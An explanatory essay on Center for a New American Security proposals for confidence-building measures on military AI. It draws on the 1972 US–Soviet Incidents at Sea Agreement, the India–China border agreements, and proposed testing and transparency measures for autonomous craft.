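# Center for a New American Security proposals for confidence-building measures and incident agreements on military AI

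## What confidence-building measures are and why CNAS applied them to military AI

A confidence-building measure is a step that rival states take to lower the risk of a war neither wants, without banning any weapon. Examples include warning a neighbour before a military exercise and setting up a telephone line between two capitals. Since 2021, several authors at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, have proposed such measures for military artificial intelligence, especially for drones and other uncrewed craft. Their best-known idea is a set of rules for how different states' autonomous systems should behave when they meet, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on the conduct of their warships.

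Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007 as a bipartisan nonprofit. It takes no institutional positions, and its publications reflect the views of their authors alone, so each proposal belongs to the people who signed it. The main documents are these:

- 12 January 2021: Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, who had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted US policy on autonomy in weapons, *AI and International Stability* (2021).
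- 25 July 2023: Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene, *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023).
- 1 February 2024: Stokes, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China.
- 25 March 2024: Tom Shugart, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), on uncrewed craft in the Indo-Pacific.
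- November 2025: Stokes, Scharre and Josh Wallin, *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (2025), an article for the news site Breaking Defense.
- 4 May 2026: Stokes and Daniel Remler, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

Horowitz and Scharre made the basic case for confidence-building measures on military AI, and Shugart cites it as his starting point. Their report drew on workshops held in 2019 and 2020, with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. They presented the measures as preliminary ideas for others to examine and did not recommend any of them.

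### The four kinds of measure

The idea of confidence-building measures comes from the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders accepted that war might still come, but both wanted any war to result from a deliberate decision. They set up a hotline less than a year after the crisis, and in 1975 a European security conference in Helsinki made confidence-building a formal concept.

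Marie-France Desjardins (2004), in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, sorted the measures into four kinds, and both Shugart and Horowitz and Scharre use the list:

- Exchange of information. The hotline of June 1963 let American and Soviet leaders ask each other directly what was going on.
- Inspections and observers. An army might invite a rival's officers to watch a large exercise, so that they can see it is not the start of an attack.
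- Rules of the road. The 1972 agreement restrained dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet ships.
- Limits on operations and readiness. India and China have agreed to restrict military build-ups along their disputed border.

The India-China border agreements suggest roughly how much to expect from confidence-building measures. They did not prevent deadly clashes between the two countries' troops in 2020. But the soldiers fought mostly with fists and clubs, and Horowitz and Scharre think norms against firearms, based on agreements from 1996 and 2005, probably kept the death toll down. This is a reasonable guess, but it can't be tested. Cooperation on the border has continued to deteriorate since, and Shugart notes that some Indians now regard the agreements as nearly meaningless.

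Desjardins is a sceptic whose book warns that enthusiasts have oversold confidence-building measures. Shugart adopts much of this scepticism along with the list. He argues that successful agreements are rare and that negotiating one can use up trust the two sides could have used elsewhere. An agreement may even make a crisis worse, if a state treats the other side's breach as a reason to escalate.

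Horowitz and Scharre add that these measures work only where the parties share an interest. They point to cyberspace, where the United States, China and Russia have no clearly shared interest in how states behave and years of talks have produced few effective norms. Their case for military AI therefore depends on the belief that no major power wants its AI systems to cause an accidental war.

### Why they did not propose arms control

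Arms control is an agreement to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons or features of weapons. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) contrasts this with the dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. Lonergan classes these two as confidence-building measures, defined as voluntary and non-binding, because they have no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI work or shift the balance of power between them.

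The boundary between confidence-building measures and arms control is less clear in practice. Horowitz and Scharre accept that rules of conduct for autonomous systems could be legally binding, though they see no need for that. They also list a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed submarines and bombers as a confidence-building measure, but it is arms control by their own definition, which covers any agreement to forgo fielding a weapon. What a state would have to give up matters more than the label, and most measures in the 2021 report would require states to give up very little.

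Horowitz gave the main reason for this modesty at a panel that CNAS held in March 2021, *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*. AI is a general-purpose technology, and "it's not like we had arms control for electricity." Deciding what a treaty would count is much harder for AI than for missiles, because the same AI methods sort personnel files and pick out targets. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told the panel that the prospects for binding UN rules on AI or any other weapons issue were slim anyway because of the political climate.

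Horowitz and Scharre also mention in a note the old arms control dilemma that the more useful a weapon looks for winning wars, the harder it is to regulate. Shugart takes this point furthest. Militaries already field weapons that come close to any reasonable definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, such as the Israeli Harpy, a drone that hunts for electronic emissions and destroys itself on the target. In a war between the United States and China, each side would try to cut the other's communications, so a craft that can fight without a link would be far more valuable than one that cannot. Shugart expects self-restraint to give way under that pressure, and therefore focuses on rules for peacetime. Supporters of a ban could fairly answer that the weapons that look inevitable are the ones that most need a treaty, but they would still have to explain how anyone could check compliance.

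### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

CNAS researchers worry about two routes to an unwanted war: accidental and inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation, in Shugart's usage, starts with an accident or an unplanned event. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, for example, bad weather and false radar returns led American forces to believe that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them. The apparently imaginary attack helped bring the United States into direct war with North Vietnam. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose consequences a state fails to foresee, as when Germany marched through Belgium in 1914 without expecting Britain to declare war over it.

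The two call for somewhat different remedies. After an accident, a quick and credible explanation may be enough, and a hotline can carry one. A government that meant to do what it did has no such excuse to offer. What might have helped is knowing beforehand which acts the other side would treat as grounds for war, and agreed rules can supply some of that knowledge. (Horowitz and Scharre mostly write of "inadvertent" conflict for both.)

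Shugart concedes that few major wars have begun with a close encounter between ships or aircraft. Many historians now think that Germany wanted a war in 1914 and found an occasion to start one. Even the Tonkin case is not a clear example, because the US defense secretary at the time appears to have misled Congress about it. History therefore gives only weak support to the fear that a drone collision could set off a war.

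Shugart relies instead on conditions specific to the United States and China. An incident would probably happen in waters that China claims and the United States regards as international, so each side would blame the other. The two militaries were barely using their communication links when Shugart wrote. In missile warfare at sea, the side that lands the first effective strike tends to win, so a commander who expects an attack has a strong reason not to wait. These conditions are good reasons to think that a crisis could move fast once it began, but they are weaker evidence of how likely a drone is to start one.

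### The risk argument of 2021

An uncrewed craft may be remotely controlled or autonomous. A person at a console directs a remotely controlled craft over a communications link, while software chooses at least some of an autonomous craft's actions after launch. The difference lies mostly in the code, and some craft can switch between modes. Sailors who watch a drone boat approach can see its course, speed, lights and perhaps its weapons, but not whether a person or a program is choosing the course. Shugart lists this among the things outsiders cannot readily verify, along with how the craft will react if someone fires on it.

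Horowitz and Scharre start from the premise that machine-learning systems are brittle. These systems find patterns in large sets of examples and often fail when conditions differ from those examples. A self-driving car may be safer than a human driver on most roads but cause a fatal crash in a situation that a person would have handled easily. The problem is worse in war because the events that matter most are rare. For example, there is no large set of real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system. Thorough testing would expose some of these faults, but a military has a motive to cut testing short if it fears that rivals will field their systems first, and this motive is strongest just before and during a war.

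Horowitz and Scharre think the danger remains even when a military tests properly and the software does exactly what its programmers wrote. Rival forces meet all the time in places such as the South China Sea, and governments rely on the people there to use judgment. A captain can act sensibly on an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," but they argue that a program follows its rules even where they have stopped making sense. No commander can foresee every encounter when approving those rules, so sending the craft means committing in advance to actions that may turn out to be foolish. Even without firing a shot, a drone can cause trouble by straying across a border. Horowitz and Scharre cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a false warning of an American nuclear attack in 1983, as an example of human judgment at its best.

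This step in the argument has held up less well than the others. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI had no ability to understand broad guidance, citing an August 2020 magazine article about the language model GPT-3. That is no longer true of AI in general. Language models now carry out loosely worded instructions over long pieces of work, and on the page for its current project *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, CNAS itself describes the leading systems as close to overtaking human experts in mathematics, coding and science. A narrower concern remains, because the software aboard a small drone may be far simpler than a frontier model, and a system that understands an order may still weigh "defend" against "don't start a war" differently from the admiral who gave it. How serious this is depends on the particular craft and on what its owners have tested.

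The next difficulty is recalling autonomous craft. Militaries want autonomy partly so that a craft can keep operating when it loses contact with its controllers, but nobody can call it back until contact is restored. If two governments agree to a ceasefire, some of their craft may keep fighting for a time, and either side may conclude that the other's offer was a trick.

Autonomous weapons can also make it hard to tell whether an act was intended. If an autonomous ship fires on a patrol boat, the boat's government has to decide whether the other side's leaders ordered the attack or the ship malfunctioned. It cannot inspect the code, and the other side would officially deny intent in either case. The ship's owners may not be sure themselves, since people who operate complex systems do not always know what those systems will do. Stokes and Remler were still raising the problem in 2026, using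 the example of one country's autonomous drone ship colliding with another's. They argue that talks beforehand could help each side tell an accident from an intended act.

Horowitz and Scharre admit that neither of these problems is new. Armies fought the Battle of New Orleans in 1815 after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because news travelled slowly. Governments have often been unsure whether a rival's officer was acting on orders. They argue that autonomy removes the person on the spot who might notice that the orders no longer fit the situation and set them aside. That is a real loss, but its size depends on how often such people have prevented escalation, and Horowitz and Scharre offer single cases like Petrov's rather than a count.

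The last step concerns speed. Some Chinese writers foresee a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans a "hyperwar", in which combat moves too fast for people to follow. A military that doesn't want to hand control to machines might still feel compelled to if its opponent's machines make decisions faster, even bad ones. Minor errors that are normal in war, such as fire on friendly troops, could then grow into a catastrophe before anyone intervened. Horowitz and Scharre cite two commercial cases as evidence that interacting programs can get out of control. One is the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and the other is an episode in which automated pricing on Amazon pushed a book about flies above $23 million. These cases show that even simple programs can produce results none of their owners intended, but they are weaker evidence about war, where, as Horowitz and Scharre themselves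 say, people would in most cases still decide how to respond to an incident.

Horowitz and Scharre nonetheless called talk of an AI arms race overblown. Military spending on AI was modest in 2021, and the trend looked to them more like the ordinary adoption of a new technology, as with computers before it. They feared instead a race to the bottom on safety, in which each side would field poorly tested systems because it expected the other to do the same. The rivalry has intensified since then, and Lonergan treats fierce competition over AI, "or even an 'arms race'", as an integral part of relations between the United States and China. Horowitz and Scharre also allowed that AI might help keep the peace, because better intelligence could let leaders judge a rival's strength more accurately and avoid a war caused by miscalculation.

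## The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s Admiral Sergei Gorshkov turned the Soviet navy from a mainly coastal force into an ocean-going one, and American ships began to meet it all over the world. Chai (2003), a Taiwanese naval officer, describes in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* how the two sides harassed each other. (INCSEA is short for "incidents at sea" and is also used for the agreement itself.) Ships manoeuvred so close that opposing vessels had to turn away to avoid a collision. Aircraft flew low over decks. Crews aimed guns, torpedo tubes and fire-control radars at the other side as if to attack, or shone searchlights onto its bridge. Some of this had a purpose, such as learning how well the other navy could track submarines or showing a government's displeasure. Some of it was due to hot-tempered captains, whose service had a long tradition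 of letting them act on their own.

In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from a carrier operating aircraft. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew. Pedrozo (2012) describes the two incidents in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* as the culmination of nearly a decade of dangerous encounters, but dates the *Walker* collision a year too late.

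The United States had proposed talks before the bomber crashed. The Federation of American Scientists dates the offer to March 1968, while Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at Sea*, dates it to April. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement away from public attention. According to Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, they needed only two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev.

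### The agreement article by article

The agreement has ten short articles:

- **Article I** defines the terms. A warship has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. The word "ship" also covers naval auxiliaries, such as supply vessels. "Aircraft" means manned military aircraft only.
- **Article II** tells captains to observe strictly the letter and spirit of the international collision regulations, which already applied to all shipping.
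- **Article III** holds most of the rules for ships. They must stay well clear of each other, unless the collision regulations oblige them to hold course and speed. They must not hinder the other side's formations, or manoeuvre in formation through busy shipping lanes. A ship that is watching another must keep far enough away not to embarrass or endanger it. Simulated attacks, launching objects towards passing ships and lighting up their bridges are all forbidden. Ships exercising with a submerged submarine must show a signal to warn others, and everyone must keep out of the way of ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
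- **Article IV** requires aircraft commanders to use "the greatest caution and prudence" near the other side's ships and aircraft. It forbids simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships and dropping objects dangerously close to them.
- **Article V** requires ships within sight of each other to signal when they are about to launch or land aircraft. Aircraft flying in the dark should show navigation lights where they can.
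- **Article VI** calls for public warnings, as a rule three to five days ahead, of anything on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as live firing. It also encourages wider use of international signals to show what a ship intends to do.
- **Article VII** sends reports of collisions and other incidents through the naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at its embassy in the other's capital.
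- **Articles VIII to X** cover upkeep. The agreement renews itself every three years unless one side gives six months' notice. The parties meet every year to review how it is working, and a joint committee considers further measures.

The agreement only limited how the US and Soviet navies could follow and spy on each other. It did not ban either practice or require either navy to give up ships or weapons.

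The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused. Moss, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that a deal became possible only when Moscow accepted general rules of conduct, with a promise that the two sides could return to the question. Under Article X, the joint committee was to study whether fixed distances would work. The two sides never agreed on any, so the officer in command judges what "well clear" means. In 2016 the head of the Russian parliament's defence committee, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, was still complaining about the omission.

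The first annual review opened in Washington in May 1973 and led to a protocol in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

### The CNAS account of its origins

The 2021 CNAS report by Horowitz and Scharre describes the agreement as part of SALT I, the first US–Soviet accords on limiting strategic nuclear arms, and says negotiations began in 1967. Neither claim matches the record. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* is a separate document, number 7379 in the department's treaty series, and took effect when it was signed on 25 May 1972. The SALT I agreement on offensive missiles followed on 26 May, as the copy in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* shows. Both were among nearly a dozen agreements from the same summit. The American proposal for the incidents agreement came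 in the spring of 1968, and talks began in 1971.

Horowitz and Scharre also credit the agreement with creating a way to communicate the presence of submarines. This applied only to exercises, during which surface ships had to signal that a submarine was below. Chai notes that no agreement of this type covers submerged operations in general.

The case for copying the agreement doesn't depend on any of these details, but the supposed link with SALT obscures one reason it went smoothly. Unlike the missile agreement, which had to go before Congress, the naval agreement was not a treaty and never faced a Senate debate, so the admirals could settle it largely in private.

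### Whether incidents became rarer

Figures on these incidents are usually cited from Sean Lynn-Jones's 1985 article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. As Chai reports them, serious incidents exceeded 100 a year in the late 1960s. John Lehman, then US Navy secretary, counted only about 40 potentially dangerous incidents between June 1982 and June 1983, and credited the agreement with the drop in collisions and near-collisions. Lynn-Jones judged the agreement a success, and called it "quiet" because the US Navy did little to publicize it.

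Pedrozo gives the same two numbers but says the fall took place within two years of the agreement. A drop from 100 to 40 by 1974 would be strong evidence that the new rules caused it, whereas a drop over some fifteen years could have many other causes. Lehman's count covers a specific twelve-month period, so the slower decline is more credible.

Even that version compares "serious" incidents with "potentially dangerous" ones, and such counts depend heavily on who is counting. Winkler's 2017 book *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 hostile encounters from 1945 to 1972, according to Bogart's review. That is hard to reconcile with more than 100 a year in the late 1960s, unless the two lists use very different thresholds. The book also lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, but these include encounters with China, and the agreement gave navies a new reason to record incidents.

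Navies also miss some incidents. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), an order from March of that year, acknowledges that American forces had been underreporting incidents with Russia and reminds them to report violations within 15 days. An encounter that seems safe and professional under the Navy's other criteria may still violate the agreement, and a simulated attack from beyond visual range may not trigger the usual report. The order concerns recent years rather than the Cold War, but it is still a reason not to rely too heavily on any single total of incidents.

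Dangerous incidents probably became rarer after the agreement, though the size of the drop is much less certain. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) finds a substantial drop over the agreement's first decade, and Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

### Détente, fear of losing ships, or the rules

The agreement came at the height of détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s, so the two navies might have behaved more cautiously even without it. Its first big test was the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them, but this doesn't show that the agreement was responsible, because détente was still under way and both governments had strong reasons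 to stay out of the fighting.

The early 1980s are a better test because relations soured after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. According to Winkler's dissertation, changes in American policy and strategy were also bringing the two fleets into closer contact. If détente alone had reduced incidents, they should have risen back towards the level of the 1960s. Lehman's figure of 40 comes from this period.

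US–Soviet relations did affect behaviour, though. In April 1980 the American landing ship *Harlan County* went to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and Washington alleged eight violations in just over two weeks. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy then considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets could then claim the Americans had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow but turned down the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. It raised its complaints, and the hosts repeatedly replied that their navy was not the force that had invaded Afghanistan.

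In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the channel the agreement provided. According to the American admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet, the harassment then stopped. At the next review the Soviet officers were conciliatory and discussed their conduct openly.

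Lehman described the same pattern in more routine matters. When the Soviets made a habit of some type of harassment, the Americans raised it at the annual meeting "and those practices stopped." The Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. This is better evidence than the totals because in each case a specific complaint came before a specific change. But nearly all the witnesses are American naval officers and officials, who had reason to think well of their own channel.

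Chai points out that a navy has far fewer ships than an army has vehicles, so each ship is valuable. The fear of losing ships probably helped most by giving each side a reason to keep the agreement. It can't explain the change by itself, since both navies had as much to lose in 1967 as in 1977, though the accidents of the late 1960s may have made the fear more vivid.

Most of the agreement's rules were not new. Captains already had collision regulations in the 1960s, but these had not stopped them from deliberately risking collisions. Under the agreement, reckless behaviour led to a formal complaint, which the captain's own admirals had to answer at a meeting with the other navy. On this evidence, the agreement reduced incidents, and the complaints and annual reviews probably contributed more to that than the wording of Articles II to IV.

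### The Black Sea bumping of 1988

On 12 February 1988, off the Crimean coast, two Soviet warships deliberately struck the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* to push them out of waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The American ships had entered those waters under a programme of voyages that tested Soviet claims. Pedrozo counts the collisions among the problems in the agreement's record, although the agreement applied only on and over the high seas.

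This was a dispute about law, so a better lookout or a clearer signal would not have prevented it. The United States held that warships had a right of innocent passage, meaning peaceful transit through another country's territorial waters without asking permission. The two governments settled the dispute the next year with a joint statement on how they interpreted the law. Rules against unsafe manoeuvres work best when both sides agree about who may be where, which seriously limits their use in the South China Sea, where the parties lack that agreement.

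### Which features made it work

Chai, drawing on Winkler and the maritime scholar Mark Valencia, lists seven reasons for the agreement's success, including its simple rules and the culture that navies share. Four seem especially important: contact between the navies, privacy, conduct that both sides could see, and the professionalism of the people involved. Supporters often add that the fleets were roughly equal.

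Contact between navies has the best support. Winkler's dissertation finds that it did more to change behaviour than ordinary diplomacy, which had produced mixed results over the air incidents of the 1940s and 1950s. Individuals partly set the tone. Before the first review, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel told the American delegation not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. When the Soviet delegation arrived without its luggage, its leader, Admiral Alekseyev, demanded to know where it was. Weinel replied that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Although this was untrue, Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

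The Soviet navy also had its own reason to value the agreement, which gave it a direct relationship with its American counterpart that the army did not have, in a country that thought of itself as a land power. Captain Edward Melanson, an American delegate, thought this explained why Soviet officers tried so hard to save the agreement after the KAL 007 affair. Such a channel may therefore succeed partly because of rivalry between one country's military services.

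Admitting fault was easier in private because neither side had to impress an audience. Each navy also sent its complaints well before the meeting so that the other could investigate them. The agreement has no inspectors, but the conduct in dispute was visible, and photographs, charts and ships' logs usually showed which ship had turned into the other.

The US and Soviet fleets were very different, but each could harass the other, so each had something to offer in a deal. Around 1970 the Soviet navy had more submarines and 25 cruisers to the Americans' nine, while the Americans had the carriers and better technology. Pedrozo argued in 2012 that China's navy was too weak for such an agreement and that signing one would flatter it. China's navy has since become the world's largest by number of ships, so this objection is now much weaker. Pedrozo also objected that the 1972 rules bound only military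 forces, while most Chinese harassment came from civilian agencies and fishing boats, and this objection still applies.

The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed similar agreements with Moscow, and the United States and China later reached looser understandings along the same lines. American and Russian officers held a review of the 1972 agreement at Newport in July 2017, but that November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. The two navies were still meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Review meetings can correct behaviour that a government is willing to change, but if low passes are its policy, the other side can do little at the meetings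 except complain.

### The India–China border agreements

Horowitz and Scharre credit two agreements with limiting the deaths in the 2020 India–China border clashes. In 1996 the two countries agreed not to open fire within two kilometres of the line of actual control, which separates their forces. A 2005 protocol added that troops who came face to face should not use or threaten force at all.

The deadliest clash came on 15 June 2020 in the Galwan valley, where 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died. The clash broke the 2005 protocol, but both sides followed the rule against shooting. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said a few days later that the Indian troops had carried firearms but not used them because of long-standing practice under the two agreements.

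This is more direct evidence than the naval case offers, because a senior official named the rule as the reason for the restraint, but it is not conclusive. Jaishankar was answering critics who wanted to know why the soldiers had not defended themselves. The habit of not shooting was also older than the rule, as the last fatal shooting on that border had been in 1975, two decades before the 1996 agreement. The agreements probably strengthened a custom that both armies already followed. The custom did not fully hold during the crisis, and in September 2020 each side accused the other of firing warning shots.

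The two cases also rely on different kinds of rules. A soldier can tell at once whether anyone has fired a gun, but what counts as "well clear" or "caution and prudence" is a matter of opinion. That may be why soldiers obeyed the ban on firearms during a brawl in which they ignored the general promise not to use force. However, people can do a great deal of harm without breaking such a clear rule.

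### What changes when no captain is aboard

The 1972 agreement does not fit uncrewed craft well. A boat with no crew does not meet the agreement's definition of a warship and could at best count as an auxiliary. The definition of "aircraft" excludes drones, so the agreement did not cover the American drone that a Russian fighter struck over the Black Sea in 2023. New definitions could fix this fairly easily.

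The reliance on judgment is a harder problem. An experienced captain knows roughly what "well clear" means in a given sea, and expects the opposing captain to know it too. The designers of a simple autonomous boat have to turn the phrase into numbers, and two navies may choose different ones. More capable software might apply the looser standard sensibly, but the other side would have no shared training or custom to help predict its behaviour. Uncrewed craft therefore reopen the question of fixed distances, which the negotiators put off in 1972. Moss already favours them for aircraft, arguing that radar and satellite positioning make distances easy to measure and that a captain has to guess the pilot's intent when an aircraft passes low overhead. Chai wants them in sensitive parts of the Taiwan Strait, where the two navies have little experience of dealing with foreign ships. The drawback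 of a fixed distance is that a rival who knows it can steer right up to it.

The shared fear of loss would also weaken. Both navies wanted to protect expensive ships and their crews, and a government may be much more willing to risk a cheap drone. But a collision that kills nobody also gives the other side less reason to retaliate.

Removing the captain would have some advantages. Software has no temper and no urge to show off, so incidents caused by hot-headed officers might disappear, although those caused by orders would not. After a complaint, a navy could correct the software on every craft of that type, which is quicker than retraining hundreds of officers. But its officers could no longer ask the captain what had happened and would have to work it out from the craft's records. They might be reluctant to share those records with a rival, because the same data could reveal how the craft's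 sensors and software work.

The annual meetings, the attaché channel, the privacy and the practice of checking conduct from outside could carry over to an agreement on military AI. Photographs and radar tracks can show that a craft came too close, whether a person or a program was steering it.

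## The range of measures in the 2021 CNAS report

Most of the measures in the 2021 report by Horowitz and Scharre concern what rival governments tell each other about military AI, how they test it, and how much of a role they give it in nuclear weapons systems. The report also includes rules for encounters between autonomous craft.

The list grew out of *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Orbis*. In it, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until they have fought with it, but that talks like those held in the Cold War could help them learn sooner. They also examined the conditions that produced the early Cold War measures and concluded that such measures would probably fail today unless governments adapted them. Horowitz and Scharre then drew on their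 workshops to develop specific measures, and gave the benefits and drawbacks of each.

### Norms, talks and a code of conduct

The easiest measure is for a government to state publicly how it means to use military AI. The Pentagon did this in early 2020, when it adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. ("Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that starts to behave in unintended ways.) Officials who want more caution can cite such a statement within their own ministry, and other governments may follow the example. However, a state that promotes AI ethics while using AI for repression discredits itself and, if nobody objects, the norm as well. The benefit at home looks more dependable than the one abroad because it doesn't require rivals to believe the statement.

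Track II dialogues, in which experts from rival countries talk without speaking for their governments, were already under way in 2021. Because they commit nobody to anything, they carry little risk but can achieve only so much by themselves. Some participants may later bring what they have learned into government. At the CNAS panel of March 2021, Scharre said that over nearly two years of talks, Chinese military experts had seemed much like American ones in their awareness of the technology's limits and their wariness of binding rules. He said they cared less about law and ethics but were deeply concerned about keeping human control. An authoritarian government has its own reasons to want control over its weapons, which weakens the argument, sometimes made by Americans, that rivals with different morals will accept no limits. Scharre's account is one participant's impression, though, and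 Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the panel that Chinese speakers at international events often worry about speaking out of turn.

Direct talks between militaries could go further. If one side sent an autonomous vehicle into a disputed area, the other could ask how it would behave. They could also ask each other about automation in their nuclear forces. Officers have less need to look tough in private. But such talks are hardest to hold when trust is low, which is when they matter most.

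In February 2023, for example, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports several explanations from researchers. One was that Chinese officers thought such channels made brazen American behaviour seem normal. Another was that nobody wanted to take the blame for a mistake or carry the message to superiors. If either explanation is right, a better telephone line would not have helped.

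Governments could also agree on a written code of conduct for adopting military AI. It would not have to be legally binding, and it could contain almost any other measure on the list, so its value depends on what goes into it. A vague code might use up the momentum for something more specific. Talks on a detailed code might collapse over a single clause and split into rival forums, as Horowitz and Scharre think has happened with rules for cyberspace. Even if a code succeeded, a country that gave up some AI projects because it trusted the code would be exposed if others cheated. Democracies might suffer most because they are more likely to keep the agreements they sign. Horowitz and Scharre expect these incentives to favour an informal code that limits no capability, which would be safe to sign but would do little to restrain countries.

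### Four measures on testing

Other measures deal with unreliable systems. They include markings to show how autonomous a craft is and zones that autonomous craft must avoid, which would fit alongside an incidents agreement. Four more are meant to stop militaries from cutting tests short:

- Leaders could publicly stress the importance of testing, preferably while spending more on it. A critic might say that this discourages experiments, but Horowitz and Scharre answer that experiments and tests are how faults come to light.
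- Governments could publish how they test military AI without revealing what any particular system can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. It promotes strict reviews but does not release the reviews themselves.
- Governments could agree on international standards for good testing, building on existing standards for civilian AI. Nobody could enforce or verify them, but they would give like-minded states something to converge on.
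- Civilian scientists from rival countries could work together on AI safety. The precedent is the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in space.

Publishing test procedures relies on honest self-reporting, which has worked poorly under the Biological Weapons Convention. Parties to the convention declare their relevant activities on forms. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that submissions have been scant and inconsistent, mostly because states are unwilling to submit them and partly because some lack trained staff. Some states also submit wrong information because they are short of time or their agencies fail to coordinate, and these honest mistakes can create the suspicion that the forms were supposed to remove.

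### When to help a rival test its weapons

A more serious problem with the testing measures is that, if they work, a rival will have better weapons as well as fewer accidents. Horowitz and Scharre raise this problem several times without settling it. They say a country would have to weigh the danger from unsafe enemy systems against the danger from effective ones.

Sharing is worthwhile when *aL* is greater than *wD*, where *a* is the amount by which sharing lowers the chance of an accidental war, *L* is the loss from such a war, *w* is the chance that the two countries fight anyway, and *D* is the extra loss from facing more reliable weapons if they do. With hypothetical figures, if sharing cuts the chance of an accidental war over a decade from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of the two fighting anyway is 5%, sharing is worthwhile as long as the extra loss from the rival's better weapons is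 less than a tenth of the loss from an accidental war. Nobody knows the real figures, and *w* may itself rise if the rival gains enough faith in its weapons to start a war, but the inequality still helps to identify when sharing is worthwhile.

Whether a state has reason to help a rival fix its military systems depends a lot on who would suffer if they failed. If a targeting program mostly hits the rival's own troops, its enemies have no military reason to help fix it. But if a warning system falsely reports a nuclear attack, the supposed attacker could be destroyed in response, so it has a strong reason to help. Better warning also adds little to the rival's power to strike first.

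Shoker and colleagues argue that safety and performance are different lines of research for large AI models, so states could cooperate on safety while keeping performance research to themselves. For example, a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safety feature. This distinction is much weaker for weapons. A drone that reliably recognises its target is both safer and deadlier, and Horowitz and Scharre themselves argue that good testing produces more effective systems.

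Some military safety features, however, add little or no fighting power. At the CNAS panel, Toner gave the example of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. According to Toner, the United States gave this technology to the Soviet Union because neither side wanted a rogue Soviet officer to be able to launch. The lock did not make Soviet missiles more accurate. A comparable feature for a drone might be a reliable way to stop it, or to bring it home when it loses contact.

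Sharing knowledge helps only if the rival lacks it. The race to the bottom that Horowitz and Scharre feared comes from haste, not ignorance. A military in a hurry needs evidence that its rivals aren't rushing, and they could provide some by publishing their procedures and approval steps, without revealing anything about how to build weapons. Horowitz and Scharre suggest limiting disclosure to procedures for a different reason, to avoid giving technical help. The limit loses little if the rival's problem is haste, but if the problem is ignorance, it removes most of the benefit along with the risk.

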